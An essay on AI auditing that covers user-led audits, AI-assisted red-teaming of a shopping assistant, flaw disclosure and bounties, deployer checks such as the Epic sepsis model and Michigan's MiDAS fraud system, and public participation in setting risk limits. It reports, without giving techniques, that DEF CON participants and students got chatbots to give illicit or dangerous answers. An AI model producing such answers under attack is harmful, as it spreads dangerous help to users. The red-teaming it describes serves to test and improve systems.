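Early research looked at faults people came across in daily life. In 2021 Shen and colleagues called this practice everyday algorithm auditing. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) credits this research with finding that users notice failures experts overlook, especially those that appear only in particular situations.

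A year later, Michelle Lam and colleagues presented IndieLabel, a tool for what they called end-user audits. A person without technical training labels a small number of texts, and the tool uses other people's labels to predict how that person would label the rest. The person can then compare their judgements with a classifier's across a large collection, although most of their judgements are the tool's predictions.

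At a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI, and found ways to make them give instructions for illicit acts.

### What participants found

Four recent studies organised users' auditing more closely. Deng and colleagues built a website that guides users through an audit, and Park and colleagues gave users AI helpers. Solyst, Peng and colleagues (*Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, 2025) worked with teenagers. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (*Whose Knowledge Counts?*, 2026) asked teachers in Hawai'i to design their own auditing tools.

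| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 45 students at one American university | 40 minutes testing Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then three weeks of optional online discussion | None |
| Solyst and colleagues | 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 | One two-hour workshop testing an image generator, Google's image search and its search suggestions | The same teenagers before and after a 15-minute lesson on bias |
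| Zhao and colleagues | 22 public school teachers | A one-hour workshop discussing AI outputs and sketching tools to audit them | None |
| Park and colleagues | 71 students on one American university course | 12 minutes testing a shopping assistant with AI help and 12 minutes without | The same students with and without help |

The website showed the images for two prompts side by side. Users were asked what they saw, why it was harmful and to whom, and what a repaired result would look like. The students filed 164 reports, 74 per cent of which compared two prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the images for "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

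Knowledge of a subject helped participants in the other studies spot errors. A teenager who crocheted noticed that a generated picture of a garment had no recognisable stitches, and another teenager saw that a picture showed the wrong species of shark. A teacher in Hawai'i asked ChatGPT to arrange traditional stories for the school year, and it confused two stories about the demigod Māui, one about finding the islands and one about capturing the sun. The state's standards required pupils to learn such stories, so a teacher who knew them less well might have taught the wrong one.

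Researchers and online workers mostly agreed with the participants' reports. Solyst and colleagues accepted all 32 log entries in which the teenagers were sure they had made a system go wrong, and saw harm in 19 of the teenagers' 20 final reports. In about 80 per cent of cases, online workers who checked the university students' reports could understand why the student found the output harmful.

This agreement suggests that the faults were real, but doesn't show that experts had missed them. No study gave professional auditors the same system and amount of time. Deng and colleagues describe some of the faults as previously undetected, but their evidence is that students noticed harms they had at first overlooked and developers found the reports informative. They also cite an earlier study as an example of bias that expert auditors had failed to detect. In that study, disabled people who reviewed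 generated images found that the images tended to show disabled people as sad, lonely, inactive and in wheelchairs.

The Hawaiian examples are persuasive for a different reason. Few engineers could recognise a confused Hawaiian story, but a developer could have hired someone who would. A fair test would give experts and users equal time, then have judges identify the faults that only one group found, without knowing who filed each report.

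What participants found also depended on what the organisers showed them. After the lesson on bias, the share of the teenagers' inputs about identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11 to 48 per cent. Students who viewed more of the website's 50 worked examples from earlier expert audits filed more reports per prompt they tried, but the reports were often close variations on the examples. One student looked at an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles, then reported on professional and unprofessional head shots. Organisers who want users to find what experts missed should therefore let them work freely before showing them expert examples.

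### When AI systems help the users

Park and colleagues gave their students three AI helpers. One suggested attacks on the shopping assistant, one flagged possible failures in the conversation, and one drafted a report. On average, 14.2 per cent of a student's attacks succeeded with help, compared with 4.0 per cent without it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no success with or without it.

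The students judged whether an attack had succeeded, so part of the increase may reflect looser judgement. They rated 43 per cent of exchanges as high or critical in severity when they had help, compared with 14 per cent when they didn't. When the second helper flagged a failure, the student recorded the same type of failure 96 per cent of the time. They also submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. But although the helper flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, the students counted only 51 as successful attacks, and some complained that it reported harmless conversations.

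When given suggested attacks, students tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack, compared with 2.5 without them. But as a group they had already covered every kind without help, so the suggestions added no new kinds. Six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking.

An auditor who receives an AI-drafted report can't easily tell whether it reflects a person's judgement or only the AI's. Park and colleagues therefore propose recording what the AI wrote and what the user accepted or changed. They also suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which involved AI help, to show how much of the improvement was real.

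### From a report to a repair

None of the four studies followed a fault through to a repair. Ten developers reviewed the students' reports on Stable Diffusion and found them useful, but the students had not tested those developers' own products. The teachers' tools existed only as sketches. One would trace who wrote a source and who taught its author, because in Hawaiian tradition, knowledge is judged partly by its lineage. Some of the teenagers doubted that companies would act on reports.

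Four specialists who work on AI evaluation in online retail reviewed Park and colleagues' results. One asked whether she could replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a repair, and another described a similar cycle of testing, fixing and retesting. Retesting requires a report with the whole conversation, the version of the system and the reason for calling the result a failure, not just a statement that the assistant gave dangerous advice.

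Public pressure has sometimes worked where reports might not have. Solyst and colleagues recall that in 2020 British teenagers protested against an algorithm that set exam grades and treated poorer pupils worse, and the government stopped using it. The pupils were affected by the algorithm but did not use it themselves.

Publicity can also distort a developer's priorities. One of the ten developers said that comments from other users who were surprised by a fault would help a team decide what to fix first, because they were a sign of what might attract attention on Twitter. Deng and colleagues object that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people harmed. A fault that affects a small group and surprises nobody else could go unfixed for a long time.

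### Why rare failures need a way to report them

The best argument for involving users is their number. Suppose the chemistry tutor gives a dangerous instruction once in every 100,000 uses. If an auditor runs 300 expert tests that resemble ordinary use, the chance of seeing a failure is about 0.3 per cent. A million ordinary uses would produce about ten failures on average, with a chance of over 99.99 per cent of at least one.

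But the developer learns only of failures that someone reports. If each use fails independently with probability $p$, and users report a share $r$ of the failures, the chance of at least one report in $n$ uses is

$$1-(1-pr)^{n}$$

| Share of failures that users report | Average number of reports from a million uses | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
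| 1 in 10 | 1 | 63% |
| 3 in 10 | 3 | 95% |
| All | 10 | over 99.99% |

If users report one failure in a thousand, the developer learns no more about this fault from a million uses than from 1,000 expert tests. That rate is an assumption, and real rates will differ between products and faults. A report button next to each answer could raise the rate for faults that users recognise, but a student who doesn't know enough chemistry to see that the instruction is wrong still wouldn't report it.

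Someone at the company also has to notice the report. If staff read a random 100 of 2,000 reports, each report has a 5 per cent chance of being read.

One detailed report can make expert tests much more likely to find a failure. Suppose the dangerous instruction appears only in Portuguese, which accounts for one use in 1,000, and affects one Portuguese answer in 100. An expert who knows from the student's report to run 300 tests in Portuguese has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the same number of tests were spread across languages in proportion to their use.

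### Coordinated flaw disclosure and bounties

The software industry has an established procedure, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for reporting security weaknesses. The person who finds a weakness tells the maker privately and publishes the details only after the maker has had time to fix it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop, describes a proposal for an AI version called coordinated flaw disclosure. The proposal's main parts are fuller public descriptions of each model, automatic checks of reported flaws, a way to settle disputes, and a scope that expands as people find new uses for AI.

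In the chemistry example, the student might send her question and the tutor's answer to a shared reporting desk. A program would repeat the question many times to see how often the fault recurs. If the developer denied that it was a fault, an adjudicator would compare the answer with the developer's description of what the model is meant to do. Once the developer fixed the model, the desk could publish the case. If students began to use the tutor to plan experiments at home, the procedure would expand to cover that use.

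A shared desk would address a problem that Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised at the workshop. He said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that many companies use through the developer's service. If the student told only the university, every other product built on the model could keep the same flaw. Lauren McIlvenny, from a Carnegie Mellon University team that responds to AI security incidents, added that the flaw may be in the software around the model. The person who finds it may therefore not know who can fix it.

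Bounties give people a reason to report, but the method of payment affects how they search. The students in Deng and colleagues' study tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report they filed. One developer thought it would be unfair to pay only for reports, but feared that paying for time would attract people who pretended to search. Another suggested bonuses for faults in areas that nobody had examined. A company could combine a modest fee for time with such a bonus.

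HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, told the workshop that its programmes had made AI models safer and reduced participants' legal risks. Stanford HAI's account gives no figures to support this, and HackerOne has an interest in promoting bounties.

### What users can't judge, and what the work costs them

Users can't safely test whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon. Most couldn't tell a workable answer from nonsense, and posting a workable answer on a public forum would spread it. The four studies avoided this problem by choosing less dangerous subjects, and Solyst and colleagues told the teenagers not to enter anything unsuitable for school. Users can still notice when a chatbot fails to refuse a dangerous request and report it privately, so that a specialist can assess the answer under secure conditions.

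Users may also mistake chance for bias. If an image generator draws men and women equally often, a set of six images for one prompt will still show only men one time in 64. Deng and colleagues' students tried roughly 800 sets of prompts, and in 800 sets of six images from such a generator, chance would produce about a dozen that showed only men. An auditor can check a report of bias by running the prompt several hundred times.

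Repeating a test can't settle whether an output is offensive. Some of the teachers in Hawai'i saw no bias in a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, while others objected to it because the fruit is associated with the islands' colonisation. Some of the teachers had never heard of the *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they couldn't judge a generated picture of one.

A majority vote may make this problem worse. Deng and colleagues had 84 online workers check the students' reports. For a few reports, most checkers saw no reason for concern, although everyone on the research team understood the harm. The researchers suspected that these reports came from people from groups with few members among the checkers. Voting could therefore discard the reports that users are best placed to make. Zhao and colleagues propose sending doubtful cases to a more experienced member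 of the community instead, but have not built or tested such a system.

Participants seldom resemble the full range of people who use a system. Two of the four studies used university students, and most of the teenagers were girls with some experience of computing. Deng and colleagues chose students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an untested tool. Their students labelled each report with the groups affected, and 69 per cent of these labels named race or gender. The students may have looked for those faults most often, so this figure doesn't measure the share of the image generator's faults that concern race or gender.

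Some designs reduce this problem. Deng and colleagues' website showed users which subjects others had neglected. Twelve of the 45 students said this encouraged them to explore those subjects, but race and gender remained the dominant subjects. Park and colleagues display failed attacks alongside successful ones, so a reader can see how often each kind of attack was tried and how often it worked.

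The work can also upset people. When the teenagers recorded their feelings about the images they reported, they chose surprise and disgust most often. User auditors may have to invent abusive requests as well as read the answers. Park and colleagues give this as one reason to hand some of the work to AI. Their AI helper can write the requests, though users still have to read the answers.

Solyst and colleagues obtained consent from parents and teenagers and let participants skip any activity. They noticed that the teenagers laughed and talked when they tested systems together, while using the reporting tool was more solitary and less pleasant. Deng and colleagues want companies to pay user auditors fairly and protect them from harmful material, as researchers have urged for content moderators. None of the four studies reports measuring participants' wellbeing afterwards. Deng and colleagues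 sent the students a survey four months later about how their views of AI had changed, but did not ask whether the images still troubled them.

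## What deployers can evaluate that developers cannot

A university that runs an AI chemistry tutor can review thousands of conversations, read complaints and compare exam results from before and after it introduced the tutor. A student who gets a wrong answer sees only that one failure. The developer of the underlying model may have the conversations, but it knows little about what happened afterwards.

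### Who holds which evidence

Kalkar and colleagues divide the information that evaluators need into upstream information, about how the developer built the model, and downstream information, about what happens when an organisation uses it. Suppose a benefits office buys a tool, built on a frontier model, that flags unemployment claims as possible fraud. To find out whether the tool treats claimants properly, an auditor would need evidence from companies and caseworkers.

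| Question | What the developer holds | What the benefits office holds |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model learn from? | The training data and its sources | Only what the developer shares |
| Did the model change last month? | Version records and test results | A sudden rise or fall in the number of flags |
| Does the tool read claims correctly? | The format the model expects | The claim forms and the software that converts them |
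| Do caseworkers check the flags? | Usually nothing | Logs of each check, and the caseworkers themselves |
| Had the flagged people committed fraud? | Usually nothing | Investigations, appeals and refunded penalties |

Sometimes nobody has the downstream information. Kalkar and colleagues note that organisations often don't collect it, even when the developer deploys its own system. The office, for example, might log every flag but never ask caseworkers why they accepted it.

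### From the model to the benefits office

Suppose the developer states that its model catches 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones, and an auditor confirms both figures. Half of the claims in the test were fraudulent, so about 95 per cent of the flags were correct. The deployer receives 10,000 claims, of which only 200 are fraudulent. At the same error rates, the model flags 180 of those and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones, so only 27 per cent of its flags are correct.

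How many of those 490 people are wrongly penalised depends on the office. If caseworkers investigate every flag and clear four-fifths of the innocent claimants, 98 people face a penalty. If software sends out penalties automatically, all 490 do. At another office, an old form might put the employer's name in the wrong field, and the 5 per cent figure might no longer hold.

Because of such differences, Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the uses and conditions the auditor examined. They add that the same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and that only the screening may need an independent evaluation. Repeating a full audit at every office would be very expensive, but auditors could reuse the developer-level results and check only the share of fraudulent claims, the forms and the caseworkers' reviews, which differ between offices.

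### The sepsis model at a Michigan hospital

The best-known case of a deployer checking a vendor's figures involves a much simpler system than a frontier model. Epic, whose software stores patient records in many American hospitals, also supplied a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

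Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but at the hospital it was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. About 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In only 7 per cent of sepsis cases, it flagged a patient whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics.

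The hospital could find this out because it knew who developed sepsis and when treatment began. The study covered one hospital, and its researchers worked for the deployer, so it was an outside check on Epic but not a third-party audit. Epic objected that the researchers had left out the local tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. That may be a fair defence of the model, but it means hospitals could not know what to expect from Epic's published figures alone.

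In 2022 Epic revised the model and began to recommend that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. Two years later, researchers at the same university found that the original model did much worse when they left out scores it had produced after clinicians began treatment (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024). Part of its apparent accuracy seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion is of little use. Only someone with the hospital's timestamped records could have found this.

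### What hospitals can monitor

In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) concluded from discussions with hospital leaders, developers and regulators that many health systems lack the expertise and information to anticipate the risks of clinical AI. They also warned that limited staff and money could widen the gap between richer and poorer systems.

Ordinary safety reporting misses some of these failures. Patients and relatives are often the first to notice harm, but most clinical AI is invisible to them. A patient who gets antibiotics late won't know that a model gave her a low score, and her doctor may report the delay without mentioning the model. A software update can also change how a tool behaves without staff realising.

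Joyce and colleagues suggest that each hospital keep a searchable list of all its AI tools, with a named person responsible for each. Staff could mark possible AI involvement on the safety reports they already file. Some health systems have an AI specialist review every such report. Joyce and colleagues also recommend tracking near misses, which are more common than injuries and can expose a weakness before it hurts anyone. Where possible, the people who oversee a tool should not be the ones who introduced it, because those who introduced it may not want to find that it was a mistake. These measures cost much less than a study of 38,000 hospital stays, but they depend on someone recognising a failure. They would probably not have revealed that the sepsis model was missing two-thirds of cases, because nothing alerts staff when the model misses a case.

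### Audits of whole systems

Research on auditing AI together with its surroundings is still young. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, published in August 2026, covers 58 documents selected from 4,259. It identifies three places where faults can arise:

- between parts of one system, for example when software garbles a patient's record on its way to the model;
- between a system and the people who use it, for example when doctors rely too much on its advice about whom to treat first;
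- between two AI systems, for example when one model summarises a record and another uses the summary to predict risk.

Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor. Nearly three-quarters used an internal approach, and more than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was. Only 26 per cent described vendors taking part. Model providers and the organisations that built on their models rarely worked together to trace a fault through both systems. In an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, the company's dependence on outside partners for training data and models limited what it and its auditors could examine.

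These figures describe the research literature up to November 2024, which may differ from what companies do. Almost two-thirds of the documents proposed a method without applying an existing one, and the databases searched may have missed industry and community work. Still, only 7 per cent of the documents assessed oversight, meaning who has the authority to make and overrule decisions, and this is where the benefits office most needs help. Some papers measured only the model but presented the result as an assessment of the whole system. An auditor who did that at the office would report the 5 per cent error rate and overlook the automatic penalties.

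*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical method. In this paper from Carnegie Mellon University, "assurance" means examining both a system and the process that produced it, with the aim of improving them. The framework consists of a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each group, a table for grading the system against good practice, and a template for the report. The groups include the leaders who chose the system, its developers and deployers, the people who use it and the communities it affects. At the benefits office, an assessor could therefore compare how the director and a caseworker describe the review of flags.

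Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, a tool that labels documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the framework is usable in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system, but say future versions need more flexibility and attention to timing. The designers ran both trials themselves, so the results don't show that other assessors would find the same problems. Nor do they show that the systems improved afterwards. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies. They define a third party as anyone outside the team that builds and deploys the system. That could include a colleague from another department, who would be less independent than an outside auditor.

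### Michigan's unemployment agency

Michigan automated its search for unemployment fraud in October 2013 with a system called MiDAS. A later review of more than 22,000 fraud determinations found that 93 per cent involved no fraud, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026). In 2024 the state settled a class action for $20 million on behalf of about 3,000 claimants, less than $7,000 each on average before any legal costs. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists a separate suit against the system's vendors as unresolved.

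The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had the claims, the appeals and contact with the claimants, so in principle it was better placed than anyone to discover the errors. But it did not fully control its own data. Kalkar and colleagues, citing research by Escher, Banovic and Green, report that it relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to meet data requests. When the state's Auditor General asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely information, which impeded later audits. In a reply to the auditors, the agency acknowledged that an ageing system and "vendor dependence" had affected its ability to make necessary changes (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023).

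The agency also had a reputation to defend. WKAR's *Report finds UIA ineffective in processing unemployment claims during pandemic* (2023) says that state auditors found 11 problems of the most serious kind, and that the agency had overpaid $6.6 billion during the pandemic. In a statement headed *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), the agency replied that it had acted on recommendations before the auditors published them. That may be true, and new managers can reasonably object to blame for old failures. But an outsider can't easily tell whether data are missing because of a vendor's limits or an agency's reluctance, since the auditor lacks the same data in both cases.

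A buyer can avoid much of this problem before it signs a contract. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* recommends that public bodies require access to documentation, change records and incident reports in their contracts. Once an agency has moved millions of claims onto a vendor's system, it can't credibly threaten to leave. Kalkar and colleagues also propose a legal requirement for developers to give upstream information to auditors of deployed systems. The auditor would tell the deployer how the model performed in the deployer's setting without revealing the developer's trade secrets.

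Courts can force disclosure too, although usually after the harm is done. When Idaho's automated tool cut the care budgets of people with developmental disabilities, a court ordered the state to disclose the training data, the formula's weights and each person's inputs and results. It also ordered the state to redesign the tool and test it regularly.

### A deployer's own interests

Deployers have some reasons to want a truthful audit. A hospital whose sepsis model fails loses patients and wastes nurses' time, and it can refuse to buy the next model. But a deployer may also gain from a system's errors. Tech Policy Press' *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* points out that Michigan benefited when its fraud accusations were correct, while the people it falsely accused bore the harm of its mistakes. A system that made many accusations could look successful to a manager who counted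 only the money recovered.

A deployer can honestly report an error rate that is far too low if it counts only successful appeals. In the example with automatic penalties, the tool wrongly flags 490 people and correctly flags 180. If one in ten of those wrongly flagged appeals and wins, the office sees 49 successful appeals among 670 flags and may report an error rate of 7 per cent, when the true rate is 73 per cent. An auditor should therefore investigate a random sample of all flagged claims, including those nobody appealed, and a sample of unflagged claims to estimate how much fraud the tool misses.

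Some deployers are less forthcoming. Reporters investigating the algorithm that Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for fraud checks obtained its training data only because officials had unknowingly included it in another file. The public waited six years after the algorithm's introduction for a full account of how it worked, according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023). By then, Rotterdam had stopped using it. In Barcelona, by contrast, the public employment agency cooperated with outside researchers throughout a fairness audit, described in *Applied and Filtered* (2026). A European research grant supported the work, so the researchers did not need the agency's money.

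### Whom verification should serve

Some state measures are broader, but Illinois's audit law and the federal proposals for licensed verifiers focus on frontier models and catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this approach confuses whom to evaluate with whose decisions the evidence should support. A developer has to decide whether to release a model, while a hospital has to decide whether to buy it, which patients to use it for, and how closely staff should check its advice. Finding that the model can't help build a weapon doesn't settle any of the hospital's decisions.

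The paper also argues that everyday harms are more common than catastrophes but fall outside the definitions lawmakers are considering. Under a draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October, the government would act only on imminent catastrophic risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, and only if they could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Wrongly accusing 20,000 unemployed people of fraud would not meet that threshold. In a survey the paper cites, 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI for at least one business function.

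The paper's third argument is that if governments and philanthropists now fund methods and training that suit developers, the field may later be unable to answer deployers' questions. This is plausible, since auditors tend to specialise in work that gets funded. But two of the four authors run an initiative that tests AI in real use, so they have an interest in the paper's conclusion. The paper also accepts that internal tests or existing rules are sometimes enough, which leaves open how many deployers need an independent verifier.

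Auditors are in short supply, so there is a case for sending them where the risks are gravest. A hospital can switch off a bad tool and compensate patients, but nobody can undo a pandemic, and most of its victims would never have used the model that helped cause it. A fault in a frontier model can also spread to every product built on it. Kalkar and colleagues themselves list severity and irreversibility among the criteria for deciding which systems need independent evaluation.

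Whether this argument succeeds depends partly on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a team of auditors could either cut by a tenth the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, or prevent 40 deaths a year by checking hospital tools. Working on the disaster would save 100 lives a year on average if its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, but only one if the chance is 1 in 100,000. People who disagree about where to send the auditors may have different estimates of that chance, although some would also give extra weight to avoiding a disaster from which society might not recover.

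Audits of developers and audits of deployed systems don't always compete for the same people. In one account of auditing radiology software, a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reading every case in which the AI had failed. Neither the radiologist nor a specialist who tests models for deception or help with biological weapons could do the other's work. Money, legislators' attention and good statisticians are easier to move between the two kinds of audit. Governments could therefore reserve the scarce frontier specialists for developers and train existing health and benefits inspectors to examine deployed systems. Some gaps would remain, because many administrative AI tools in American hospitals fall outside federal regulation. The inspectors would also need a legal right to the developer's information, or they could have to wait for a vendor's data, as Michigan's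 auditors did.

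## Whether users and affected people should help decide what counts as a pass

Auditors can measure how often an AI system fails, but someone has to decide how much failure is acceptable. Developers of frontier systems mostly decide this themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 10 per cent for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk. It found no evidence that the company had asked the public, but gave partial credit because the company had drawn on research and industry discussions.

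Ziosi and colleagues include affected members of the public among those who should help define acceptable risk. But they list only developers, researchers and risk specialists for the trade-offs involved in deciding whether to release a model. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers and standards bodies set the rules, while communities would receive a public statement and combined results after the evaluation.

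### Four degrees of participation

People can take part in an audit to very different degrees. The table uses the example of a companion chatbot, which people talk to for friendship.

| Degree | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying evidence | A user reports that she can't stop talking to the chatbot at night | The auditor, who judges what the report proves |
| Being consulted | A thousand people say how much dependence they would accept | The developer or regulator, who may ignore them |
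| Sharing in the choice of criteria | Users and relatives vote on the committee that sets the limit | The whole committee |
| Sharing in the verdict | Lay members vote on whether the chatbot passes | Auditors and lay members together |

The planner Sherry Arnstein drew a similar distinction in 1969 with her ladder of citizen participation, which ranges from staged consultation to citizen control. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues apply the ladder to written rules for AI models in *Living constitutions* (2026). They don't insist on any one rung, but want anyone making a proposal to say which rung it occupies and why. Even a vote can give lay people little influence, since one lay member on a committee of nine changes the result only when the other eight split evenly.

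In the fourth degree, "verdict" can mean the audit's finding or the decision that follows from it. If the limit is 1 per cent and the auditor measures 4 per cent, the chatbot has failed, and there is nothing to vote on. But someone still has to decide whether it may stay on sale. Kalkar and colleagues call evaluation findings "evidence, not verdicts" and leave that decision to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers. Lay members could sensibly share in it. They could also help make the finding when the criterion calls for judgement, such as whether the chatbot manipulates its users.

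### The claim of those who bear the risk

A limit on risk determines how much harm some people may suffer so that others can benefit. Expertise alone can't settle that trade-off. If people who may be harmed have a claim to take part in such decisions, they have a claim to help set the limit.

Beltoft and colleagues base a similar claim on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. This principle requires only that people *could* agree, so the argument for actually involving them needs another premise, that nobody can reliably tell what people would accept without asking them.

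The main objection is that a panel of volunteers, unlike an elected legislature, has no mandate to speak for everyone else. Random selection would make the panel fairer but could miss the people most at risk. If one user in 20 is seriously dependent on a companion chatbot, a random panel of twelve users has a 54 per cent chance of including none of them. Organisers could reserve seats for such users, but they would then have to decide which groups deserve seats. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs the process makes such choices before anyone participates.

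The best reply is that legislatures have mostly not set these limits, so a panel would be taking over the decision from a company rather than a legislature. Once elected lawmakers set a limit, the panel has a much weaker claim to decide, though it could still advise them.

Users and affected non-users may also want different limits. Manheim and colleagues want both those who benefit from a model and those it harms to be represented in discussions of what to audit. Suppose 30 per cent of the population use a chatbot, and 95 per cent of users but only 40 per cent of non-users accept a loose limit on dangerous answers. A simple vote would approve the limit by about 57 to 43 per cent, even though most non-users opposed it. Requiring both groups to agree would protect non-users but could produce a deadlock. If no limit existed before, a deadlock would leave none in place, which favours whoever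 wanted none. A committee that requires agreement therefore needs a provisional limit until the groups agree on another.

### Local knowledge, technical competence and secrecy

A second argument is that including users and affected people should produce better criteria. Committees can write criteria only for harms they have thought of, and people who live with a system may know of others. The studies of user auditing support the idea that these people know of harms, although they don't show that experts would have missed the same faults.

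A critic could accept both premises and still deny that users need a vote, since a committee can learn what users know by asking them. Users may also lack the skills to turn their experience into a test. Someone may know that she has felt lonelier since she started using a companion chatbot, but not know how to test whether the chatbot is the cause.

The work can be divided so that specialists decide how to measure loneliness, while the whole committee decides whether to measure it and how much of an increase is too much. Giving lay members a vote also makes it harder for the specialists to hear their concerns and then leave loneliness out. Lay members would need some training, as well as staff who work for them rather than for the developer, which adds to the cost.

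Secrecy is a stronger objection to letting users and affected people judge whether a model passed than to letting them help set the criteria. Judging the results of a weapons test might require them to read dangerous answers. To help set the limit, they need to know what different limits would mean for the public, and experts can usually explain that without revealing the test questions.

Participation also takes time. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a new model about every two months. A committee that spent four months on each release would always be about two releases behind. It could avoid this by setting limits once a year for a class of systems and letting auditors apply them to each release.

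### Trust and decoration

One argument for involving users and affected people is that an audit helps outsiders only if they believe it, and they are more likely to believe it if people like them took part. It isn't clear that people want this. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 56 per cent of Americans said they would trust "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails for AI, which suggests that many people would be content to leave the work to specialists. However, the survey came from Fathom, which promotes such experts.

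Trust is also useful only when the audit deserves it. A developer could put two users on a committee, give them an hour to read 200 pages, and advertise the audit as democratic. The audit would be no better, but people would rely on it more. *AI-Voyager* (2026), which presents a system to help the public read and revise AI rules, cites earlier research that warns against superficial or extractive participation. Zhao and colleagues note that companies may use Indigenous knowledge to train AI without returning any benefit to the people who supplied it.

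Organisers can make decorative participation easier to detect by announcing beforehand which degree of participation they offer, and by publishing what participants asked for and what happened to each request. Beltoft and colleagues would also include the losing side's proposal in the final document, along with who supported it and why. If the same group loses in every revision, readers can see the pattern and ask whether someone has captured the process. They want the same body to write both the majority and minority versions, because a badly drafted minority version would be easy to dismiss.

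### What happened when patients took part

Health care has much more experience than AI of letting users and affected people help set the criteria. Study results there differ depending on whether researchers looked at how the process worked, which criteria people chose, or whether patients became healthier.

The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes in England, brings Experts by Experience on inspections. These are people who have used such services or cared for someone who has. They talk to residents and relatives and report what they learn, but the inspectors decide the rating. Most research on inspections concerns how they are carried out, and there seems to be no trial that compares inspections with and without these experts, so their effect on ratings or residents' health is unknown.

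The Dutch health care inspectorate has also experimented with involving citizens. *Including citizens in institutional reviews* (Adams, van de Bovenkamp and Robben, 2015) examines what the inspectorate expected from their involvement and what happened. *Inspectors' responses to adolescents' assessment of quality of care* (Rutz, van de Bovenkamp and colleagues, 2018) looks at how inspectors dealt with young people's judgements. A teenager may judge a service by whether the staff listen to her, and an inspector whose written standards don't mention listening may not know how to use her judgement. Such case studies can help explain why inspectors use or ignore citizens' judgements, but they can't establish whether care improves.

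The clearest evidence on criteria comes from a Canadian randomised trial, *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues, 2014). Six communities chose priorities and quality indicators for chronic disease care. Patients and professionals chose together in some communities, and professionals chose alone in the others. The trial included 83 patients and 89 professionals.

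Committees with patients gave more priority to access to care, support for self-care and patients' part in clinical decisions. Committees of professionals alone gave more priority to the technical management of single diseases. Discussion between patients and professionals increased their agreement on common priorities by 41 per cent. Including patients raised the cost by 17 per cent and the time needed to reach agreement by 10 per cent. Professionals were about as willing to use the indicators whether or not patients had helped choose them. The trial shows that patients can change what a health service measures without causing long delays, but it does not show that their choices improved anyone's health.

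Clinical guideline panels already share decisions in this way. NICE, the body that writes guidelines for England, appoints at least two lay members to each guideline committee, with the same status as the professionals. There is little evidence about the effect. A Cochrane review (Nilsen, Myrhaug and colleagues, 2006) found only six trials of public involvement in health policy, research, guidelines and patient information, with 2,123 participants in total. The best-supported result was that involving patients made information leaflets more relevant and easier to understand.

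Researchers have measured how patient involvement affects health mainly in cases where patients supply evidence. In patient-reported outcome measures, patients answer set questions about their own symptoms or abilities, such as how far they can walk before and after a hip replacement. A Cochrane review (Gibbons, Porter and colleagues, 2021) covers 116 randomised trials in which clinicians or patients received the answers during treatment. Sharing the answers probably improved patients' quality of life slightly and helped them communicate with their doctors, but probably made little or no difference to pain.

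Basch and colleagues (2017) ran a trial with 766 people having treatment for advanced cancer at a New York hospital. Those who reported their symptoms online, with alerts to nurses when symptoms got worse, lived for a median of 31.2 months, compared with 26.0 months for those who had usual care. The patients did not set the thresholds for the alerts or judge the hospital, so the result supports listening to patients more than letting them help decide what counts as good care.

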